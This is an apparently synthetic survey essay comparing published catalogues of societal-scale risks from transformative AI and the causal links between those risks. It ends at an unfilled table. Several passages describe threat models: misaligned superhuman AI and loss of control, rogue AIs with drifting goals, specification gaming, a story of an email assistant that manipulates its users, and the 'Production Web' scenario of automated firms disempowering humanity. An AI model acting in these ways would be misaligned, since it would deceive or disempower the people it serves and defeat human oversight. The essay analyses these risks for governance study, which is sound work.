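# Catalogues of societal-scale risks from transformative AI, and how the risks depend on one another

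## What is a societal-scale risk from AI, and why list such risks?

A societal-scale risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible harm from AI to a whole society, rather than only to particular people or firms. Common examples are war, lasting dictatorship and the loss of human control over AI systems. Since the 2010s, researchers, companies, governments and international bodies have published many lists, or catalogues, of such risks. A taxonomy is a catalogue that sorts risks into categories by a stated principle.

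Most catalogues discuss risks one at a time, although the risks are connected. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda written at Oxford, names many of the risks that later lists repeat, but Dafoe cautions at the outset that many connections in it "are not made explicit". A government that treats two linked risks as separate problems may miss their shared cause, or may worsen one while working on the other.

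### Transformative AI

The lists are mostly about AI more capable than any that existed when they were written. Dafoe calls this transformative AI, meaning advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". An older and stricter definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the funder then named Open Philanthropy. It requires AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who met this definition thought it meant something much smaller, partly because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution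 changed these measures more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

The definitions differ in the size of the change they require and in whether that change must happen. Dafoe's covers AI that could bring radical change, whereas Karnofsky's covers only AI that actually brings the transition about, which nobody can confirm until afterwards. Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three alternatives. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition, or if it were itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives one. It would also qualify if it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks involved in most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or in jobs that account for over half of world wages. An observer can apply only this last test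 without waiting to see whether a transition happens.

The lower bar works better for a catalogue of risks because it includes cases like surveillance. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that AI surveillance appears able to irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, yet ranks this change far below an industrial revolution. Karnofsky left open whether a leap in surveillance would count as transformative, but it clearly does under Dafoe's definition. Dafoe admits that a wider concept may draw attention away from the very largest effects, but adds that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people either.

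When these definitions appeared, they described a future that might be decades away. In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Some of the listed dangers already have small precedents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, gives early examples of "specification gaming", in which an AI system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Today's systems, or at least their near successors, can fairly be described as AI that *could* bring radical change, whether or not they ever bring about change on Karnofsky's scale.

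### How large is "societal"?

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) distinguishes harms at the scale of individual people from harms at the scale of an entire society, but also counts harms to individuals and groups as societal when they are "sufficiently widespread". The term therefore covers both damage to something everyone shares, such as the financial system, and separate harms to a large enough number of people. The paper gives no threshold for "sufficiently", so the boundary is unclear.

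A societal-scale harm can also fall short of a historic disaster. One of Critch and Russell's examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage.

Two narrower terms describe the most severe societal-scale risks. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, over a wide area, but eventual recovery is possible. The people affected need not die, since their examples range from the Black Death to mass unemployment. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

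Existential risks differ from catastrophic ones more in their permanence than in the number of dead. Grey and Segerie classify AI-enabled authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as existential, even if it kills no one. This makes the existential category hard to apply, because people living under such a regime could only guess whether it would last forever.

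### Outcomes and risk factors

Catalogues tend to mix two sorts of entry, and an example from outside AI helps show the difference. In June 2010 a "flash drought" (one that sets in unusually fast) hit western Russia, followed by an extreme heat wave. Hunt, Femia and colleagues (2021) traced the effects in *Agricultural and food security impacts from the 2010 Russia flash drought*. Heat and smoke from wildfires led to about 11,000 excess deaths. The wheat harvest fell by more than 20 million tonnes, roughly a third. Russia banned wheat exports on 5 August, and the world price of wheat rose from $149 a tonne in June 2010 to $318 in February 2011. Bread riots broke out in Mozambique and Egypt.

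The deaths are an *outcome*, a harm people fear for itself, while the drought is a *risk factor*, a condition people fear because it makes harmful outcomes more likely. One test for an outcome is whether people would still mind it if it led to nothing further. The drought fails this test, since the same dry summer over an empty desert would have troubled nobody. Some outcomes are also risk factors. For example, riots kill people, and they can also bring down a government and start something worse.

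Dafoe's summary of the dangers of AI puts "reinforced totalitarianism" in the same sentence as an AI race, a competition in which large gains from being ahead tempt the competitors to give up safety or other values. Totalitarianism is a harmful outcome, whereas a race is dangerous mainly because it can lead to harmful outcomes, such as an accident or a war. Dafoe worries about a race because work on safety plausibly takes time and resources, which racers are reluctant to spend.

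The distinction helps prevent double counting. If a list treats a race and the accident it causes as separate risks, adding them together counts the same harm twice. Grey and Segerie avoid this by leaving races out of their main categories and calling them "risk amplifiers". However, they also call accidents risk amplifiers, even though an accident can be an outcome in its own right.

### Four kinds of link

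*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which crises in different global systems become connected: common stresses (shared causes), domino effects (causal chains) and feedback loops between systems. Writers on regulation add a fourth link, the risk trade-off. The Russian drought and its aftermath involved all four.

**A common cause** can raise several risks at once. The hot, dry summer killed people in and around Russian cities and also ruined the wheat harvest, but neither harm caused the other. Better hospitals would have saved lives without saving any grain. So when two risks rise together, preventing one may not prevent the other, because they may only share a cause.

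In a **causal chain**, one risk, once realised, brings on the next. Crop failure cut world wheat stocks, which together with market panic raised the price of wheat. Bread then became more expensive, which helped bring people onto the streets. Every step also depended on causes outside the chain. Poor harvests in Australia and Canada and a drought in China tightened the market too, and Hunt and colleagues state that wheat prices alone did not produce the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, which took place in a region with long-standing poverty and inequality.

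Politics also affects whether the last step happens. A research brief from the Strauss Center, a research institute at the University of Texas, argues that democracies are more likely than autocracies to see urban unrest when food prices are high, especially developing democracies, where food takes a larger share of household income. Egypt was not a democracy in 2011, so this is at best a tendency. Still, a chain of events that looks inevitable when written down can stop partway in one country and run to the end in another.

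In a **feedback loop**, two or more risks make each other worse. *Food prices and the multiplier effect of trade policy* (Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, 2016) models one in the food market. When the world price jumps, exporting countries restrict exports and importing countries lower import barriers to protect their own consumers. A small country that does this alone has no effect on the world market. When many countries do it together, supply falls and demand rises, so the price rises again. Governments then add more measures, in response to each other's policies and no longer to the harvest.

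Whether such a loop settles down depends on how much each round adds compared with the one before. Suppose each round's rise is a fixed fraction *m* of the previous round's. The total rise is then the original shock multiplied by 1 + *m* + *m*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *m*) as long as *m* is below one. If *m* is one half, the total is twice the original shock. If *m* is one or more, the total grows without limit unless something outside the loop stops it.

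Giordani and colleagues tested their idea on monthly data for 77 countries and 33 food products from 2008 to 2011, a period with 281 recorded measures. Because prices and measures influence each other, they estimated both effects together. Each extra percentage point of trade under such measures was associated with staple food prices 1.1 to 2.8 percent higher. *Covid 19 and Food Protectionism* (2020), a World Bank paper, gives their overall result as a 13 percent average rise in world food prices from uncooperative trade policy alone. Food prices in those years were more than 80 percent above their 1990 to 2006 average. On these numbers, the feedback loop amplified the price rise, but most of the rise had other causes.

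A **risk trade-off** occurs when a measure against one risk raises another. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, borrows the idea from medicine, where "iatrogenic" harm is harm done by the treatment. The measure aims to reduce the *target risk* and raises the *countervailing risk*. For example, Wiener cites US figures showing that early passenger-side airbags saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The target risk of Russia's export ban was a shortage at home. The countervailing risk fell on countries such as Egypt, Tunisia and Turkey, where contract prices for wheat soared at once. The ban did not work well at home either, where the official price of a subsistence basket still rose by 30 percent or more within months.

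Wiener thinks it almost certain that the risk regulation of the preceding three decades had done more good than harm, and does not conclude that governments should regulate less. Wiener's criticism is that specialised agencies each focus on their own target risk and neglect side effects elsewhere. Sometimes a better design avoids the trade-off, as with an airbag that protects adults without endangering children.

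One event can be part of several of these links. The export ban was a step in the chain from drought to riots, part of the price loop, and a trade-off between Russian and foreign consumers. The labels describe relations between events, and anyone who wants to intervene has to know which relation is involved.

### What a catalogue is for

Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy of risks useful only so far as it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. A taxonomy can be easy to write and cover every possible case without doing either. They give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

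They therefore put finding what others have overlooked first among their purposes. They take their method from safety engineers, who draw a tree of yes-or-no questions so that every possible failure falls on some branch. Their own tree sorts harms by who is accountable, and it has a branch for harms for which no single group is accountable. Most earlier technical papers on large-scale AI risk had studied a single misaligned system, meaning an AI with the wrong goals, and had paid little attention to harm from many systems interacting. A list can also expose gaps in research. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists some topics without references, and according to its introduction, a missing reference suggests a gap in the literature.

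Critch and Russell classify risks by accountability, which also helps assign responsibility. If one company knowingly sells a harmful product, a court or a regulator knows whom to pursue. In an event like the flash crash, each program may have done what its owner wanted, so punishing a culprit would not fix the problem, and the traders need common rules instead.

Catalogues also help people set priorities, though listing a risk is not an estimate of its likelihood. Grey and Segerie sort risks by severity partly because money and attention are limited, and because people can't learn from an existential catastrophe as they usually learn from safety failures. Dafoe focuses his agenda on extreme risks for different reasons, including that markets are less likely to address them, and he notes that this focus does not imply the risks are probable.

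Lawmakers also need catalogues, because a company cannot assess risks that nobody has specified. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the broad social harms that such models could cause. Such a duty needs a definition of those risks and, in practice, a list. The wording has legal consequences, unlike that of a researcher's list, because developers may have no duty to address a risk that the drafters leave out.

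## Which large-scale risks do the lists name?

Dafoe's 2018 agenda contains two different lists of risks. The abstract names seven: labour displacement, inequality, an oligopolistic world market, reinforced totalitarianism, strategic instability, shifts and volatility in national power, and a race to build AI at the expense of safety and other values. The introduction names four sources of catastrophe: robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI with the wrong goals, and the erosion of values through competition. Only totalitarianism is on both lists, and the abstract does not mention Dafoe's concern about human extinction.

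### The seven risks

Three of the seven are economic. *Labour displacement* is the risk that AI will take over people's work faster than they can find equally good work. Dafoe expects middle-class jobs to disappear and worse-paid ones to replace them. He also expects voters to react, and cites some evidence that they already do. Thewissen and Rueda found, in surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012, that people whose jobs were easier to automate were more supportive of redistribution. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found more support for nationalist and radical-right parties among people more exposed to automation. Both results are correlations from before AI could do much office work, so they are weak evidence of how voters would react to transformative AI.

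*Inequality* follows partly from the loss of jobs. Capital is spread far less equally than the ability to work, so when income moves from wages to profits, the rich get a larger share of it even if no property changes hands. Suppose the richest tenth of a country receives 30 percent of all wages and 70 percent of all income from capital. If wages make up 60 percent of national income, the richest tenth gets 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46 percent of the total. If AI pushes wages down to 20 percent of national income, the richest tenth gets 62 percent. Dafoe expects human-level AI to keep reducing wages' share of income, and thinks inequality between countries will probably grow too.

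In an *oligopolistic world market*, a few firms capture most of the value of AI. A firm with a better service attracts more customers, their data improve the service further, and serving one more customer costs very little. Dafoe thinks the growth of such "superstar" firms plausibly helps explain the falling share of income that goes to wages, in which case this risk adds to inequality. Governments of countries without a leading AI company may also subsidise and protect a national champion.

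*Reinforced totalitarianism* is the fear that AI will help rulers watch, persuade and coerce people so well that opposition cannot form. Autonomous weapons are one reason for this fear. Dictators have always needed soldiers, who can refuse orders, and these weapons could replace them.

Two entries concern relations between states. *Shifts and volatility in national power* is the risk that AI changes the relative strength of states, perhaps quickly and unpredictably. A government that expects to fall behind may prefer to attack while it can still win. *Strategic instability* means that states have strong incentives to strike first, escalate or start a preventive war. AI could cause this, for instance, by making a country's nuclear retaliation less certain or by speeding up a crisis until no leader can follow it.

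The last risk is the *AI race*, which Dafoe argues tempts competitors to sacrifice transparency, accountability and even democracy, as well as safety, to get ahead. He is particularly worried that developers won't be cautious enough before releasing their systems. He thinks safe AI may require little more than a great deal of caution, but in a race, whoever waits is at a disadvantage.

Few of these seven risks are outcomes, meaning harms in themselves. The others are risk factors, which matter mainly for what they could lead to. Nobody would call a shift in national power a catastrophe if it led to no war or conquest, and the same goes for strategic instability and the race. An oligopoly is mostly a risk factor too, since people object mainly to its effects on wages and politics. Totalitarianism is an outcome. Job loss and inequality are both outcomes and risk factors, because people mind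 them for themselves and they can also unsettle a democracy. Anyone who used the abstract to tally harms could therefore count the same war three times, under power shifts, instability and the race behind them.

### The four catastrophes

The introduction is much closer to a list of outcomes. It names *robust totalitarianism*, which the abstract also lists in nearly the same form but with a different adjective. Dafoe fears a regime that opponents could not remove, including one that a democracy slides into. *Great-power war*, which could be nuclear, might start in several ways. For example, a state might attack to prevent a rival's rise, or a crisis might escalate faster than humans could manage and become a war that nobody chose.

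*Misaligned superhuman AI* would be better than people at most things without fully sharing their values. Dafoe thinks it could lead to extinction or another permanent loss. In a 2017 survey he helped run, most AI researchers expected superhuman AI to turn out well, but most also gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

*Value erosion* differs from the other three catastrophes because it is a slow process rather than a single disaster. Each actor must keep choosing between what it really wants and what keeps it competitive, and those that choose what they want lose wealth and power. In a mild example from Dafoe's discussion of taxes, countries that compete for AI companies might cut taxes and welfare one after another until none can afford the society its citizens want. This could happen without any attack or malfunctioning machine. Dafoe thinks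 value erosion could occur even if the world escapes the other three catastrophes.

### How Dafoe connects them

One of the two lists seems to name conditions that could lead to the disasters in the other. Dafoe doesn't set out all the links between them, but he describes several. Most explicitly, he says the risk of misalignment is "likely much greater" if laboratories and countries are racing. He also links power shifts to preventive war, and he names the unequal distribution of wealth among six factors that seem especially important to whether a government is liberal and democratic. If governments merely believed that AI had great military potential, he thinks, that could be enough to make them take the lead in developing it and set off a heavily funded race.

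Some of these effects could either increase or reduce risk. Cheap mass surveillance would tend to strengthen authoritarian governments, but it might also let states check that their rivals were keeping an agreement on AI, which could help end a race.

The strength of a link can also vary, for example with the cost of safety. Dafoe describes estimates ranging from 1 to 10 percent of the cost of developing a system, which a company could probably pay and still compete, to more than the cost of development itself, which few competitors in a race would pay. He does not choose between these views. He mostly supports the links by arguing that they are plausible, and much of the agenda consists of questions about them.

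### Two newer lists

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The team thinks AI development is on course for catastrophe and wants governments to build the means to halt it. The agenda names four "core risks", which are loss of control, misuse, war, and authoritarianism or lock-in. Loss of control means that AI disempowers humanity while pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. Misuse means that malicious or careless people cause a catastrophe with AI, perhaps with a biological weapon. War means conflict between great powers. Lock-in means that any harmful values or conditions become fixed, and the main example is a stable global authoritarian regime.

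Unlike Dafoe's abstract, the MIRI agenda separates risk factors from outcomes. Racing, proliferation (the spread of powerful AI to many actors) and dangerous new technology make the core risks worse. International cooperation, good security, alignment research and the ability to halt development reduce them. The agenda also explains how some of these factors affect each other. If thieves steal a company's model, more groups can compete at the frontier, and the race intensifies. Having more groups also makes a pause harder to organise, which raises the risk of losing control.

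The team then rates four possible futures against its four risks:

- **A global halt:** low for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium for lock-in.
- **A US government project to reach advanced AI first:** low for misuse, because few people would hold the technology, and high for everything else.
- **Light regulation of private companies:** high for loss of control and misuse, medium for war and lock-in.
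- **Mutual threats of sabotage between states:** high for war, low for misuse, medium for the other two.

These ratings are one team's judgement and are not based on measurements. In the three futures without a halt, the team rates the risk of war highest where it rates the risk of misuse lowest. If the ratings are right, a government that considered only terrorism when choosing its policy could easily end up with a higher risk of war.

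Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opens *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) with a thought experiment. He imagines that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The newcomers might have hostile goals of their own (*autonomy risks*). They might obey anyone, including terrorists (*misuse for destruction*), or a dictator or rogue company might control them (*misuse for seizing power*). Even if they were entirely peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment or extreme concentrations of wealth (*economic disruption*). His last category, *indirect effects*, covers whatever else might follow from so much new technology arriving at once.

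In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that AI could enable mass destruction by giving disturbed loners who want to release a plague the skill to do it. People who already have the skill are usually highly trained, with careers to lose, and seldom want to. He reports measurements from mid-2025 suggesting that AI models were already "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thinks the best objection is that most of these loners may not have the patience for a project lasting months. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he considers the risk serious over several years and millions of people.

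Amodei repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also worries about concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of US GDP, or roughly $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had about $700 billion by January 2026. Amodei fears that such fortunes could weaken democracy without any use of force. Citizens have influence partly because the economy cannot run without them, and AI could end that dependence.

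### Matching the lists

The matches below are approximate, because the categories have different boundaries. A dash means that the list has no entry of this kind.

| Risk | Dafoe: seven risks | Dafoe: four catastrophes | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Reinforced totalitarianism | Robust totalitarianism | Authoritarianism or lock-in | Misuse for seizing power |
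| Loss of control over AI | Only through a race that sacrifices safety | Misaligned superhuman AI | Loss of control | Autonomy risks |
| Great-power war | Only through strategic instability | Great-power war | War | No category; conquest comes under seizing power |
| Power shifts | Shifts and volatility in national power | A cause of war | No category; discussed as a motive for sabotage | Part of seizing power |
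| Mass destruction by small groups | — | — | Misuse | Misuse for destruction |
| AI race | A race that sacrifices safety | A cause of misalignment | A separate risk factor | Discussed, but no category |
| Job loss | Labour displacement | — | — | Economic disruption |
| Inequality and concentrated wealth | Inequality; oligopolistic world market | — | — | Economic disruption |
| Erosion of values | — | Value erosion from competition | Partly under lock-in | — |
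| Side effects of rapid progress | — | — | Dangerous new technology, as a risk factor | Indirect effects |

Authoritarian rule and loss of control are the most persistent entries in the lists. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), a collection of bad scenarios, covers similar risks, including loss of control, catastrophic misuse and concentration of power.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists come from people who know each other's work. In his 2018 acknowledgements, Dafoe singled out Amodei for special thanks and also thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In 2026, Amodei thanked Dafoe for comments on drafts of *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), an outsider, wrote in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that the essay was a must-read, but more for its remedies than for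 its warnings.

Lists that name the same risk can also disagree widely about how likely it is. The MIRI team thinks loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. Amodei denies that arguments from first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable. If something does go wrong, he expects the cause to be some unforeseen quirk of training.

The lists agree less about war. Dafoe and the MIRI team fear that a shift in power will start a war between great powers. Amodei fears that one country will gain too large a lead in AI for others to resist it, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter that country. He therefore wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead. The MIRI team rates the danger of war as high in a future where the US government races for that lead, so the protection Amodei wants looks to them like a cause of war.

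Value erosion has faded the most, and neither newer list gives it a category. The nearest match is lock-in, which has almost the opposite cause. People under a global dictatorship cannot change course because someone has too much control, whereas value erosion happens because nobody has enough control to stop competing.

### Why do the lists differ?

Jobs and inequality drop out of the table in 2025 and return in 2026. This is poor evidence that experts had stopped worrying about them, because the lists answer different questions. The MIRI team set out to list catastrophes, while Amodei asked more broadly what should worry a security adviser. Dafoe published lists of both kinds in the same document. Jobs and inequality are among his seven risks that might pose extreme challenges for governments, but not among his four possible catastrophes.

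Mass destruction by small groups was added to the lists after 2018, although the risk was already known. Dafoe had recommended a report on the malicious use of AI and mentioned "catastrophically dangerous technologies" in passing, but gave them no entry on either list. Since then AI has become far more capable, and developers have begun to measure how much it could help an attacker.

Cybersecurity shows more directly how a new capability can change a list. In January 2026 Amodei expected serious AI-led cyberattacks but mentioned them only briefly. He thought they were much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and easier to defend against. Later that year, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* named cybersecurity first among four risks that governments should require tests for, ahead of biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other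 three. He explained that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, had shown the danger was real.

Because the purpose had changed, Amodei was now choosing risks that a tester could look for in a model before its release. Job loss and the seizure of power do not fit that description well, and he discussed them under other headings. Automated research is a risk factor, but a tester can measure it.

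Authors' interests are another possible explanation. As the head of an AI company, Amodei may have a reason to play down the harms that critics blame on such companies, yet he covers job loss and enormous fortunes and asks for close scrutiny of AI companies, including his own. But he mostly treats the AI race as unavoidable. He writes that commercial competition makes it harder to focus on autonomy risks, but also that stopping or substantially slowing AI is untenable because others would carry on. The MIRI team, which sells no AI, puts racing first among its risk factors.

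The two lists also differ on open models, which anyone can download and run. The MIRI team covers the danger from these models under proliferation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Amodei's essay was reposted, objected that the essay never mentions them and thought most of his defences would fail against them.

MIRI's choice of risks also favors its conclusion. The team admits that a halt would delay the benefits of AI, but it does not rate the four futures on that delay. As a result, no other future beats a halt on any of the four ratings. If the team had also rated the harm from delayed medical progress, a halt would probably have had at least one bad score.

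## By what principles are the risks sorted?

Dafoe, Amodei and the MIRI team mostly group risks by subject, such as war or unemployment. Other writers sort them by a principle, such as who caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, or how quickly it built up. The choice matters in practice because risks in the same class tend to get the same remedy.

### Misuse, accident and structure

In 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided risks into misuse and accidents. *Misuse* meant the unethical use of AI, usually out of malice, such as turning a drone into a bomb. An *accident* meant that an AI system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both classes direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain", the person or machine that did the damage. They added a *structural* perspective,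 which looks at the incentives and surroundings that made the damage likely.

The scheme sorts harms by what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. If the harm depended on a malicious person's motives or access to AI, it was misuse. If a more careful or competent engineer would have prevented it, it was an accident. If the danger would have been about the same whoever held the job, the cause was structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural causes to those of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

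In one of their examples, European railway timetables before 1914 interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise fast, and either completely or not at all. According to a prominent but disputed account, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

The other main example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the death a plain accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they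 would have worked under the same pressures.

Governments can counter misuse by restricting dangerous technology and punishing offenders. Engineers can guard against accidents by building systems that cope better with surprises and whose inner workings people can inspect. Structural causes require rules that bind all competitors at once, such as regulation and legal liability. Such rules are harder to set between countries because no authority stands above them, but states have sometimes managed it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

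The Uber crash also shows a difficulty with the scheme, because the engineers accepted a danger without wishing anyone harm, and neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes that well. Many disasters involve some carelessness, some bad incentives and perhaps some ill will, and there is no rule for deciding which was mostly to blame. This matters little for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who offer their three perspectives as complements, but it is a problem for anyone who treats the perspectives as separate categories and tries to count the risks in each.

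Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, keep the malicious and structural causes but divide accidents between the people who build AI and the AI itself:

- **Malicious use** has an intentional cause. Their example of the motive is the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, in order to bring about the end of the world. They recommend better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers.
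- **An AI race** has a structural cause, since competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them. The remedies are safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.
- **Organisational risks** have an accidental cause, as at Chernobyl or in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The remedies are audits, several layers of defence and strong information security.
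- **Rogue AIs** have an internal cause. The system pursues a flawed goal, or its goals drift, and people cannot control it. Here Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly suggest technical research.

Dividing accidents this way is useful because an auditor who can find an unlocked door may still miss a fault inside the model. But the four classes overlap. If a terrorist steals a model from a careless laboratory, the attack has both an organisational and a malicious cause. If someone deliberately releases an uncontrolled AI agent, Hendrycks and colleagues count that as malicious use, even though the agent would be a rogue AI. They describe chains in which one cause leads to another, and they do not claim that the classes are separate.

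### Who is accountable?

Critch and Russell's accountability tree asks up to five questions in a fixed order, and the reader stops at the first "no":

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, *bigger than expected*.
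3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, *wilful indifference*.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, *criminal weaponisation*. If they were, it is Type 6, *state weaponisation*.

Critch and Russell illustrate most of the types with invented stories. In a Type 2 story, a chatbot for stressed people becomes so popular that more than half of people in their twenties use it, and whole groups of friends leave their jobs or colleges on its advice. One remedy is to make AI systems behave more cautiously when many copies are running. It's fine for a bot to send one person to Central Park for lunch, but the park would be terribly crowded if a million copies gave the same advice.

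In a Type 3 story, an email assistant learns to make its users nervous about offending people, because nervous users accept more of its suggestions. Its makers should have measured whether people benefited from the product as well as how much they used it. If a company suspects such damage and carries on because the product is profitable, the harm is Type 4. For Type 4 harms, Critch and Russell want outside audits and AI whose decisions an auditor can understand.

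They have less to offer against weapons. To keep criminals from using AI as a weapon, they suggest scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can strip out its safety checks, but the methods available in 2023 were too inefficient to be practical. To keep states from doing so, they suggest AI that helps negotiators agree on peace terms, though they admit this may be unlikely to work.

Type 1 harms have no single culprit to audit or punish. The main example is a story called "The Production Web". In it, competing software companies sell assistants that help managers run their firms, and managers find that the software can do almost their whole job. Another version of the software does engineering work, including upgrades to the assistants. Fully automated firms work faster and more cheaply, so firms that insist on keeping human workers fall behind. For a while nearly everyone gains, as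 goods get cheaper and many people who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire.

Automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing then begin to supply one another, until together they need nothing from outside. Their software has learned its goals, a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, by imitating human business leaders. Auditors cannot follow what the firms are doing, and even the firms' own boards are unsure whether the firms still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these firms for their basic needs. The firms go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The outcome ranges from a shutdown that causes decades of hardship, at best, to human extinction.

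Critch and Russell break the story into four steps. AI spread while it was useful to its users. Competition led firms to hand over control, because automated firms worked faster and preferred to deal with equally fast firms. People failed to agree on when to slow down. Once the firms could supply one another, they no longer had a commercial reason to protect humans.

The last step is the hardest to believe. The production web becomes dangerous because it can do without human customers, and no existing industry can. Critch and Russell compare it to the oil and tobacco industries, which resisted regulation for a long time, but those industries needed human customers. A weaker version of the story is easier to believe. If people relied on automated firms for food and power, they might be unable to shut the firms down even if the firms still had some human customers. Critch and Russell mention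 ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to protect the trees. Other writers call a similar loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

Critch and Russell want regulators to guard against Type 1 harms by classifying and testing algorithms as they now do food and drugs. They also want some institution to monitor how the algorithms of many firms interact worldwide, since an audit of one firm would not reveal these interactions.

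The tree's questions are about a technology's creators and never about its users, which makes misuse awkward to classify. Suppose a terrorist downloads a company's model and uses it to make a weapon. The company intended no harm, so the tree leads to Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the company foresaw. Yet Critch and Russell discuss similar cases, including a delivery drone that someone converts to carry explosives, as criminal weaponisation. Counting anyone who adapts a system as one of its creators could fix this, but it would make the first question, about a single accountable group, harder to answer.

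### Sorting by features

A catalogue can also give each risk several labels, as *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) does with risks from other people's lists. In April 2024 the team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched an index of academic papers and seven collections of preprints. They also followed up citations and consulted experts, which brought the total to 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learns from reviewers' choices to help decide when more relevant documents were unlikely to turn up. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had added another 31 that experts recommended, and the 74 documents contain 1,725 entries.

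The team sorted the entries by adapting existing classifications until they fitted the data. The *causal taxonomy* classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurred before or after the AI's deployment. Each criterion also has an "Other" option for mixed or unspecified cases. Of the entries the team could code, 42 percent were coded as caused by AI and 38 percent as caused by humans. Intentional and unintentional harms each made up 35 percent. Harms after deployment made up 62 percent, and harms before it 13 percent.

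A separate *domain taxonomy* sorts the risks by subject. Its seven domains are:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- the safety and limitations of AI systems

The domains divide into 24 subdomains, of which the average document covers only eight. A single risk can belong to more than one domain. Some of the largest risks are hard to find in this arrangement. AI races come under socioeconomic harm, authoritarian rule is split between surveillance and the centralisation of power, and war between great powers has no subdomain of its own.

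The numbers show which risks writers have paid attention to, but are a poor guide to how dangerous those risks are. The 1,725 entries cover far fewer separate risks, because they include both broad categories and their subdivisions, and many describe the same danger in different words. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how the risks affect one another. They also have not tested whether outsiders would label the risks the same way.

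Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks more questions about fewer risks. Chin rates six of them on seven dimensions: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Three of the six show how much the ratings can differ:

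| Dimension | Question | CBRN weapons | Gradual loss of control | Geopolitical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
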